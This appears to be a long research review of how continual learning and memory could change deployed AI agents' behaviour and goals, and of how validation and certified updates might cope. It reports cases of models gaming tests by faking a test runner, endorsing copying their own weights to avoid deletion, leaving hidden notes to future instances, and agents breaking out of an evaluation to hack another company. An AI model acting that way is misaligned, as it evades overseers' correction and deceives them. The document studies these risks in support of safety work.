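### After release, the job supplies the lessons

Before release, developers choose what a model learns from, so they can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add material that teaches good conduct. An agent that keeps learning after release gets much of its training data from its job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a new phase of training with a different objective, which is to do well at whatever work the agent has been given.

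Some jobs reward bad habits. The essay compares agents in such jobs to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or who work in sales and become better at manipulating others. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. The human comparisons are only analogies, but an agent could plausibly get better at its job and worse in its conduct for the same reason.

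Cursor's engineers kept some control over what Composer learned in use, since they chose its reward and corrected its unwanted habits. Keeping that control may become harder. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer between replies from users. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result. They are also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. Each version would learn from a different workplace, and a habit rewarded in one might never appear in the others.

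Filtering what an agent learns from may not remove harmful influences, because they can be invisible in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. This is a particular concern if agents learn from each other's output.

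### Can a narrow lesson spread?

Training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, so developers who check only that task may miss the problem. Researchers reported this effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

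Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content. If so, a developer who reviews an agent's actions without their context may misjudge what the agent is learning.

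The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Most experiments on weight updates have tested refusals, so they could have missed this kind of change. But all 6,000 training answers were bad, and few jobs would produce training data that uniformly bad. Betley and colleagues cite a later experiment in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment spread.

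Researchers disagree about why misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes it to directions in the model's activations that correspond to a persona and exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open and notes that measured rates can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

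The damage may be predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterward. The hair-trigger theorem does not rule out such tests, because they use activations as well as answers.

Learning from live rewards is more like reinforcement learning than like copying bad examples, and the evidence that reinforcement learning causes broad misalignment is weaker. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, rewarded two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. GPT-OSS learned to replace the test-running program with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, mainly in coding, but the researchers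 found essentially no other misalignment. The models were not simply immune, since fine-tuning on bad examples did make both broadly misaligned.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports mixed results from an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic experiment that had found strong effects. Their worst run had an overall misalignment score of 14.8%, mostly because the model misbehaved 71% of the time on one test. GPT-OSS-120b showed little or no increase in misalignment. A habit learned from live rewards will probably spread to similar tasks, but nobody can yet reliably predict in which models it will spread further.

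### Does a well-trained character resist further training?

Many developers now try to give a model a stable character before release, often based on a written constitution. They hope that a model with good values will behave well in situations its training didn't cover. If its character also stayed stable under further training, the last term of the drift bound would stay small on untested cases.

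The best evidence on this question comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned both this model and one that had not gone through the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

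| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training in good traits |
|---|---|---|
| *HealthBench* | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| *HealthBench Professional* | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model with trained traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the comparison cannot isolate the cause, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. They also tested harmful instructions instead of harmful training, this time against a fairer baseline with equal computing power. The instructions lowered the average score on five health evaluations by 0.25 for the baseline and 0.12 for the model with trained traits. *Open Character Training* (2025) likewise reports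 that models with fuller character training stayed in character more reliably after an out-of-character reply. However, these last two results concern resistance to text in the context, which is not the same as resistance to a change in the weights.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of conflicting training could undo a motivation instilled earlier. They trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor profit reduced this to 13%.

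In conversation, both versions showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so questions about their values would not have revealed the difference. Baines and colleagues used an invented setting and a much shorter training process than a leading company would use, and they warn that their method may not match current industry practice.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later training directly rewards a model for breaking rules it was taught. They taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model under the same training. After 120 steps the two models' rates were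 about equal. In 92% of its harmful answers, the model taught the constitution reasoned that its rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in 34% of its harmful answers.

Some of the character did survive. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for cheating on coding tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks too, but on short text tasks they cheated only about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, they also lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more. Later training seems to weaken character most when it rewards the opposite behavior, and least in areas it doesn't target. An agent that learns on the job is therefore most at risk of drifting in the behavior its job rewards.

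Ongoing character training might counter this pressure. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a little of this training each day before an agent returns to work, in a cycle like Composer's. Khursheed and colleagues tried something similar by continuing to reward the model for following the constitution during the later training. This slowed the rise in harmful answers, which still reached 65% after 120 steps, and it did not reduce cheating on coding tasks. But the reward for following the constitution came from single questions and answers, while the cheating took place in longer coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training might work better if it also included such tasks.

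## Could a deployed agent acquire different goals?

Most of the changes described so far affect an agent's habits and skills. An agent that has stopped asking for confirmation is presumably still trying to complete the user's task, but carelessly. A more serious problem would arise if experience changed what the agent was trying to achieve. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, and experiments from 2026 support parts of their arguments. None of those experiments shows a deployed agent acquiring a lasting new goal without someone prompting or training it to.

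### Why a change of goal matters more than a change of habit

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization*, an essay on how an AI's values might become more coherent, defines values as what an agent finds desirable in itself and goals as outcomes that realize those values. Strategies are ways of reaching goals, which an agent usually drops when they stop being useful. Ngo doesn't think ends and means can be separated cleanly, but the definitions suggest a rough test. If an agent keeps copying its notes to a second server but stops once the operator sets up reliable backups, the copying was probably a strategy for protecting the user's work. If it instead looks for another place to keep copies, it is probably after something else.

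Validating alignment depends on an inference about goals. Testers see good behavior in some thousands of situations, conclude that the system is trying to do what its developers intend, and expect it to behave well in situations they never tried. A new habit undermines that conclusion only where the habit applies, and repeating the test will often reveal it. A new goal could undermine the conclusion everywhere, yet repeating the test might not reveal it because, as Ngo points out, a system whose values have shifted might decide not to change its behavior until it is in a position to act. Until then, it would behave well as a means to its new goal rather than for its own sake.

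### New beliefs can redirect old goals

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that an agent can start to act very differently even if its goals stay the same, because its beliefs determine how those goals apply. One of Herd's examples is a child who learns that meat comes from killed animals and becomes a vegetarian. An AI agent might similarly conclude that "people" includes some AIs, and store that conclusion in its memory. Its values of being helpful, harmless and honest to people would then apply to those AIs too.

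A simplified formula shows the effect. Suppose the agent scores each action *a* by its total effect on everyone it counts as a person:

score(*a*) = Σ π(*i*) × *u*(*i*, *a*)

Here *u*(*i*, *a*) is the action's effect on individual *i*, and π(*i*) is 1 if the agent counts *i* as a person and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose deleting an old AI system would benefit its owners by 10 and harm the system by 30. An agent that counts only humans as people gives the deletion a score of 10 and carries it out. Once the agent counts the AI system as a person too, the score is 10 − 30 = −20 and the agent refuses, although its scoring rule has not changed.

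Most of what an agent learns on the job, such as which folder a report belongs in, has no effect on its goals. Herd thinks developers will find it hard to block the few lessons that do affect goals without blocking useful ones. An agent that reflects a lot might also settle into a fixed set of conclusions, which Herd calls "value crystallization". This could make the agent better or worse, and the result might depend on the order of its experiences.

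*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* (Juggins, 2026) describes an experiment very close to Herd's example. Juggins fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 6,903 invented documents about a research consortium's finding in 2027 that the leading language models of the day count as moral persons. The model then answered 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user. It sympathized with the AI 38% of the time, compared with almost never before fine-tuning. Giving the original model a summary of the finding in its prompt had an even larger effect, so a belief stored as text may matter at least as much as one stored in the weights.

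An automated auditor also tested the fine-tuned model in seven scenarios, with five conversations in each. In an interview about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although the documents had not included it among the models that qualified. It also endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion, but said that disabling a shutdown would be illegitimate. In five other scenarios, including one where it could make unauthorized payments to an AI that complained of degrading work, it behaved much like the original model. Invented tool calls invalidated the comparison in the seventh scenario.

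The new belief therefore changed the model's behavior considerably when the conversation was about AI welfare, but very little when the belief was relevant and nobody mentioned it. This gives some support to Herd's mechanism, though the effect is weaker than the example of the vegetarian child suggests. A more capable agent might work out the implications of a belief more consistently.

### Would an agent revise goals that conflict?

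*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of essays from 2026, gives reasons to expect agents to question their goals. The third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, starts from the usefulness of reflection. Working out how to reach a goal often means asking whether some subgoal is worth pursuing, and an agent that is used to asking this may come to ask it about its main instructions. Several things could prompt it to do so:

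- An agent told to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all of these, and may rank one above the others.
- It may have to act in a new situation where nobody has worked out what people would want.
- It may change its mind about a basic concept. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about other people's.
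- Its developer may encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

An agent with persistent memory can save the conclusions it reaches through such reflection. If it shares that memory, other instances will start from those conclusions.

According to the series, reflection will probably change values mainly through what Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as "special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. A person who systematizes ends up with simpler values but must give up some earlier convictions, and Ngo calls the reluctance to do so "conservatism". An AI that values obedience and human morality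 might systematize them into doing what people would want under ideal conditions, which could be an improvement, but one that values curiosity and access to more tools might systematize them into gaining power.

Ngo also gives reasons to expect less of this in AIs than in people. In Ngo's view, human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial neural networks, so people need simple principles more. Values can also become narrower. An AI trained to acquire resources where money is the only resource might end up valuing only money.

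In *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a discussion of Ngo's essay, one critic asks why a drive to systematize should be strong enough to override an agent's particular values. Ngo replies that conflicting rules leave some cases undefined, and that a highly capable mind will notice and correct thinking that doesn't make sense. Another participant answers that the mind could just add an exception specifying which rule wins in which situation, much as chess experts gradually learn exceptions to their initial principles. This is a good objection, because an agent must somehow resolve a conflict between its goals, but it can do so with an exception such as "in performance reviews, put honesty before kindness" instead of a sweeping new value.

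Experiments on agents that can rewrite their own stated values have found few changes. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated desert with scarce water. Each agent had a permanent profile of its values, moral limits, personality and goals, along with a copy that it could edit. Once an agent had stored enough important memories, it compared the two and decided whether to revise the copy. The simulation was run three times for 40 steps, with a different amount of memory required before this comparison each time. Only eight of the 75 copies changed.

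Some of the agents started with ruthless personas, and the few relevant changes to their profiles added limits that protected others. In a longer pilot, 27 of 111 new limits concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues caution that an edited profile doesn't show a change in values or conduct. Being asked in the prompt whether they had changed may have led agents to make such statements, and Claude's harmlessness training may have counteracted the ruthless personas.

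*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that, by its strict measure, only 1.9% of simulated personas running on GPT-4o shifted their values over repeated conversations. The simulated population as a whole still ended up with different values from those the researchers had assigned. Both results can hold because the researchers measured drift from each persona's first two conversations, so a persona that never properly adopted its assigned values could count as stable.

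### Could a goal spread through shared memory?

Even if very few instances of a model form a bad goal, shared memory might spread it to the rest, as Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). For example, an AI might occasionally notice that it dislikes how its company treats AIs. Usually it would do nothing important about this, but once in a while it would write a prominent note to make future instances care more. Over a long deployment, such notes could build up into a lasting aim that motivates the AI to take power over the company.

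According to Mallen, the goals most likely to spread this way are long-term ones that involve gaining influence. Unlike an instance that cares only about its current task, one that wants to influence the distant future has a reason to shape later instances, because they would help achieve its goal if they shared it. Many such long-term goals are dangerous.

A pre-release audit could easily miss the start of this process. If one session in a million produces such a note, an audit of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of finding one, but a deployment of 100 million sessions will produce about 100. Mallen adds that auditors can build an artificial memory as large as a real one but can't easily reproduce the long chain of events that determines which notes survive.

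Mallen called the risk speculative because nobody had yet seen a clear example or knew what kind of memory would carry the values. The argument depends on several assumptions, and there is now some evidence on each.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) lists some incidents that suggest such goals may arise. An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes to future instances of itself, and OpenAI's models wrote instructions into their own summaries, including some to conceal mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute reported misaligned goals that persisted when an agent summarized its context during a cybersecurity test.

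The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their test environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had turned an internal software registry into a message board, where agents in separate runs left notes that later agents read and built on. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on this board. Agents can evidently influence one another through shared text that nobody meant them to use. But according to Das and colleagues, these agents were looking for solutions to their assigned tasks, which is different from seeking long-term influence.

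Das and colleagues tested whether memory can carry a bad goal from one session to another, using pairs of sessions on 11 leading models. In the first session, a prompt gave the agent a bad goal that it could not yet act on, for example because it lacked permission to delete files. In the second, an agent with an ordinary prompt received the first agent's memory and a task that made the action possible. The researchers counted a success if the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried it out. The table omits one model, Claude Fable 5, because safety filters blocked most of its tests.

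| Prompt in the first session | Clearly harmful goals | Undesirable goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the goal | 48% | 68% | 58% |
| Describes only the agent's values | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row comes closest to Mallen's scenario, but an automated search had selected the prompts because they produced the behavior. Some of them came close to suggesting the method. One values-only prompt told the agent, "You keep working notes on what an environment permits". In the bottom row, these models faced the same situations without the prompt and didn't pursue such goals. So the experiment measures what happens once an agent has a bad goal, but doesn't estimate how often agents acquire one.

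It's also unclear whether the second agent adopted the goal or just followed a note. Agents attempted the bad action in 72% of runs when it was possible and in 32% when the circumstances were wrong for it. An agent that really wanted the outcome would presumably have waited for a better opportunity more often in the second case. The damage to the user is the same either way, but an agent that was only following its notes should go back to normal when someone deletes them.

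In eight tests where other work kept adding to the memory, five of the goals in the notes remained almost fully effective after 100 unrelated sessions. Those sessions could add notes but not delete any, which makes the memory more durable than one that an agent regularly tidies. A note could also affect a model that rarely passed on such goals itself. GPT-5.6 Sol copied its weights to an outside server in one of eight runs when it had written the note, but in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it.

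How much knowledge an instance can pass to later ones also depends on the kind of learning. Mallen notes that when developers keep training a deployed model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, people decide which behavior to reinforce, so an instance cannot pass on knowledge directly. It would have to deliberately shape its behavior to steer the training.

Agents sometimes filter out acquired goals themselves. In tests by Das and colleagues, the three goals that faded over 100 sessions were the most harmful of those tested. One concerned copying the model's weights to an outside server, and in the 11th session an agent added a warning that the instruction was malicious. Another faded without any agent rejecting it, as unrelated text buried the note that recorded it.

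A separate model that screened notes before storage cut the success rate by about half. It worked much better on openly harmful goals than on those that looked like ordinary office policies. When the researchers removed the memory tool, agents wrote their goals into ordinary files instead, and 11% of runs still succeeded. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI will train its models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels.

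**Does selection favor these goals?** This step has the least evidence. Let *R* be the average number of new notes carrying a goal that result from each existing note carrying it. The goal spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* stays below 1. If 1,000 sessions read a note and 0.2% of them restate the goal in a new note, *R* is 2, so a goal could spread even if almost every reader ignored it. Das and colleagues measured how often readers acted on a goal, but not how often they restated it.

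In their results, clearly harmful goals, including gaining power and escaping control, succeeded less often than goals such as softening a user's emails. This is weak evidence against Mallen's claim, but it isn't a fair test because the prompts were chosen to make agents pass on every kind of goal. A better experiment would give agents a range of values, let them share a memory for months, and record which values became more common.

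### Personas that spread through people

The closest real-world case of selection among AI goals works through people instead of shared memory. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that claim to be conscious, talk mystically about spirals, and persuade users to help create more of them. These users post "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which are files that preserve a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked. Many users also published manifestos written by their personas, often with the stated aim of influencing the training data of future models.

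Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez considers a March 27 model update a likelier cause than ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, which some users credited. OpenAI introduced that feature on April 10, after the rise had begun. The evidence comes from reading hundreds of online accounts, so it can't show how common the personas were or how many seeds failed.

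These personas fit part of Mallen's argument, since a character that wants to continue existing gives its users reasons to copy it. However, *Persona Parasitology* argues that selection acts on the copied text, not on the persona's intentions. A persona that wants to help could still belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. If so, harmful text could spread through an agent's memory even if no instance had a long-term goal, and checking each instance's intentions would not be enough. The essay predicts that distinct strains, suited to different ways of spreading, will appear by late 2026. If the personas still look much alike by then, that would be evidence against strong selection.

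### How memory and reflection could help

The same mechanisms could make an agent safer. An agent that thinks through a conflict between its values might understand them better and apply them more reliably in new situations, as Anthropic hopes Claude will. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that some systematization is desirable, such as when it extends moral concern to more beings. It expresses cautious optimism that reflection will not override a well-trained character, but we don't yet have experiments that follow a capable agent through months of reflection to see how its values change.

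If the agent's memory is legible, a monitor can also notice a worrying conclusion before the agent acts on it. A reader of the essay adds that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because that choice is harder to fake. An honest agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them more accurately. If an agent can learn lasting lessons from its work, developers may be able to correct a mistake soon after it appears, but according to the essay, a method that teaches skills well may not teach good conduct equally well.

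Mallen also considers this problem easier to handle than a model that was already scheming when its training ended, because the system starts out mostly well-behaved. Developers can ask it to look for signs of a spreading goal, and they can almost always restore it to its original state. The agent that warned later sessions about the malicious note shows that such help is possible. But an agent that finds a goal persuasive may not report it, so developers would do better to ask a copy that has not been working with the same memory.

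Restoring an agent works only if it removes everything that carries the change. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. In one run, its answers remained nearly as far from the original ones as they had been before the restoration. The comparison measured differences in wording, so it doesn't show that any goal had persisted. Clearing the memories as well would give the model exactly the same input as before the edit, but in a real deployment the operator would lose everything useful the agent had learned.

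## Can validation remain a one-time event?

One validation per release can still be enough, but only if developers keep the system from changing much between releases. They can do this in several ways, but each limits what an agent can learn after deployment, and companies have strong reasons not to give up that learning.

### The case that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes its case with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting software flaws and writes secure code. These findings hold until the next version if the developer freezes the weights. But if the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct CodeBot's suggestions, the model in use after six months differs from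 the one they tested.

CodeBot might pick up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also refuse less often. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate need, so a system that learns from their satisfaction will learn to give in. Criminals who get malware are also satisfied, which strengthens the incentive to give in.

The post says such an evaluation has a "half-life", which suggests a steady decay that a developer could use to work out when to test again. Experiments so far don't show a steady rate. Refusals declined gradually in models that trained themselves, while a customer service agent with memory stayed safe for dozens of rounds before its safety suddenly collapsed.

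In the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2025) argued that much of today's evaluation and alignment work assumes a model that stays the same. Developers test the model before release, and the tests cost too much to repeat continually. In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day (500 × 1,440), too many for anyone to write a system card for each.

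Chan also said that alignment training based on reinforcement learning is too expensive for developers to repeat. That claim now looks too strong, because Cursor runs reinforcement learning on Composer in cycles of about five hours, though the aim is to make the model more useful rather than safer. Cursor tests every version, but a check that fits into such a cycle is much smaller than a full safety audit.

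How quickly a test result goes out of date may depend on model size, but the sources disagree on how. In a 2026 update of the talk, Chan said catastrophic forgetting is less of a problem now, partly because large models have more capacity and their skills interfere less with one another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, mentions some evidence that larger language models might forget more.

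The Oxford post acknowledges that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models by January 2026 and describes it as still fairly far off. Cursor was already training Tab on live use by then, though such systems are still the exception.

### Is memory a lesser problem?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative leaves memory out of its argument. If a model retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete the document, which the post compares to "fixing a reference". Removing a harmful pattern from the weights is more like "brain surgery", and nobody knows how to do it reliably.

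The comparison is fair with regard to repair, but a developer can restore older weights, and deleting a note may not remove everything the agent derived from it.

But a problem that is easy to repair can still make a test result wrong. With no change in the weights, notes about minor chores made Claude Opus 4.7 skip necessary checks far more often, and strategies from earlier work cut a coding agent's refusals by almost half. These changes are about as large as many that researchers have produced by fine-tuning. An evaluation of a model with an empty memory can therefore be out of date within days of release. Chan's talk fits this evidence better, since Chan treats learning from text in the context as a weak form of continual learning with its own safety problems.

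### Freezing, resetting and releasing snapshots

The simplest way to keep validation a one-time event is to freeze the whole system and test each new version before release. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, describes this arrangement for a robot that delivers meals in a care home. The robot's behavior changes only through numbered releases, each of which must pass regression tests (checks that what worked before still works). By contrast, a robot that learns on site could differ substantially from the certified one after 90 days.

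Not every release needs the full set of tests. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that if a new component still meets the same requirements toward the rest of the system, engineers may only need to check that component. This works for a replacement camera or a database connector, but it is unreliable for a language model's weights, because training on harmless instructions can unintentionally damage the model's refusals.

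**Resetting memory** is an option for agents that need to learn during a job. If an operator wipes the memory after every 50 tasks, testers only have to cover memories of up to 50 tasks. They can create such memories in advance by running the agent on sample work, which is much easier than imitating half a year of experience. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that even artificial memories make audits more expensive, and that companies may test without them and hope the results still hold for agents that have memories. The essay expresses cautious optimism that this will be enough for agents whose learning is bounded and stored as text.

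The experiments on memory are less encouraging, because they show that frequent resets don't guarantee stable behavior. Five easy problems were enough to change how often an agent used a tool, and notes from a single chore could make an agent stop checking its work. Testers would therefore have to run the agent with its memory full as well as empty. Resets also erase useful lessons. An operator could include the best notes in the next release, but would have to test the agent with them, because people can't reliably tell from reading a note how much harm it will do.

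A company can also keep the learning system to itself and release only tested snapshots. In the version the essay considers plausible, each snapshot would directly replace the one before, and the company would release snapshots as often as it could test them thoroughly. Only trusted partners with hard research problems would get access to the learning system.

This protects the public from untested updates, but it has two weaknesses. First, a system that learns from users' reactions has to be deployed to users. Composer's training, for instance, needs data from the version it is about to update. Second, a system that stays inside the company can still do harm there, where it may have access to code, computing power and the training of its successors. OpenAI's 2023 plan was meant to validate an automated alignment researcher that would work inside the company, so developers who validate only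 what they release might never validate such a system. Internal systems can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation compromised some of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

### Validating a whole region of models

Developers could in principle let a model keep learning and still validate it only once. They would have to prove that every model within a certain region is safe, then block any update that would move the model outside that region.

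Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a way to find such regions. Let θ be the tested weights and let α hold the largest change allowed for each weight. The region is the box

*T* = {θ′ : θ − α ≤ θ′ ≤ θ + α}

Let φ measure how badly a model does on a case, for example by counting errors. The box is valid if the average of φ stays at or below a chosen limit δ for every θ′ in *T*. To check this without trying every model, a program replaces each weight with its full range of allowed values and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest possible outputs. An optimizer then makes the box as large as possible while keeping the worst-case average of φ within the limit. During later training, a rule moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

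For example, Model B from the hair-trigger proof computes *f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x* with *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1, and outputs above 1.5 are forbidden. Suppose the box lets *w*₁ change by up to 0.1 and *w*₂ by up to 0.04. For *x* = 1, the highest possible output is 10.1 × 0.14 ≈ 1.41, so every model in the box is safe. The harmful update would have raised *w*₂ to 0.2 and the output to about 2.00. The rule stops *w*₂ at 0.14, which gives an output of about 1.40. The hair-trigger theorem does not rule out this safeguard, because the box is derived from the model's weights.

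Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, extended the method to agents that learn by reinforcement. Their method, SafeAdapt, starts from a rule that labels each combination of a state and an action:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if taking action *a* in state *s* could lead to an unsafe state in the next step, and 0 otherwise

A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. A policy, meaning the agent's way of choosing actions, counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every safety-critical state.

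The proof needs a quantity that a program can bound over the whole box, and SafeAdapt uses the total probability the agent gives to safe actions. Suppose a state has *m* safe actions, and together they have more than *m*/(1 + *m*) of the probability. Then the most likely safe action has more than 1/(1 + *m*), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the agent chooses a safe one. For example, if one of four moves leads into a hole, the three safe moves need a combined probability of more than 75%.

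Let *M* be the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state. By the theorem, if the total stays above *M*/(1 + *M*) in every safety-critical state and for every set of weights in the box, then every policy in the box is safe. This holds regardless of what data the agent later learns from or how many updates it receives, whereas the drift bound weakens with each update.

The researchers tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. The agent trained on one lake and then on another with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid. EWC is the method that penalizes changes to important weights.

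| Method | Old lake: safety-critical states with a safe choice | Old lake: runs without a fall | New lake: runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After ordinary training, the agent made a safe choice in 88% of the dangerous states, but it avoided the holes in the old lake in only one run out of ten, because a single bad choice on its path is enough to make it fall. It did not reach the goal in that run either. Chan asks whether methods such as EWC could give a model a module of core beliefs that never change. In this experiment, EWC slowed the loss of safe behavior but did not prevent it. SafeAdapt's guarantee limits its performance on larger grids. On eight-by-eight grids, it reached the goal on the new lake in 88% of runs, while the other methods always did.

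A language model is very far from meeting the theorem's conditions:

- The program has to list every safety-critical state. The small lake has 16 squares. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.
- Someone has to write the rule *U*. "Don't step toward a hole next to you" is easy to program, but "don't mislead the user" is not. The rule also looks only one step ahead, so it would miss harm that builds up through actions that each look harmless.
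- The agent must always take its most probable action, whereas chatbots usually draw their words at random from the likely ones.
- The networks had layers of 64 or 256 units. The calculated ranges get wider with each layer, so in a deep network the box may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues came closest to language models. They took text representations from several commercial and open models, left those models frozen, and trained a single layer on top to detect hate speech. They could then guarantee a minimum accuracy on the original data while the layer learned from new datasets. They also dropped the need to list every case by using a random sample instead. With *N* sampled cases and a permitted chance β of being wrong, the guarantee for an error rate loosens by

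√(ln(1/β) ÷ 2*N*)

For 3,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points. That is good enough for a content filter but much too loose for assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe. The method might soon be useful for systems that add a small trainable part to a frozen model, but nobody has used it to certify the behavior of a whole language model.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind covers only the original task. SafeAdapt guarantees that the agent will still avoid the holes in the old lake, but provides no guarantee for those in the new one. In the drift bound, such a certificate would control the harm from changes in the system but not from changes in the cases.

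### Does a frozen system become unsafe anyway?

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative" to policies that keep learning, despite the objection that people can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalog its failures. They reason that because the world keeps changing, a fixed policy either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a policy that stopped learning before deployment eventually fails, while one that keeps learning adjusts to the friction.

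This argument works well for failures of competence. A frozen coding assistant may recommend a library that has since turned out to be insecure, and a frozen robot may drop things as its joints wear. Both failures are visible, so a system that learns from feedback can correct them.

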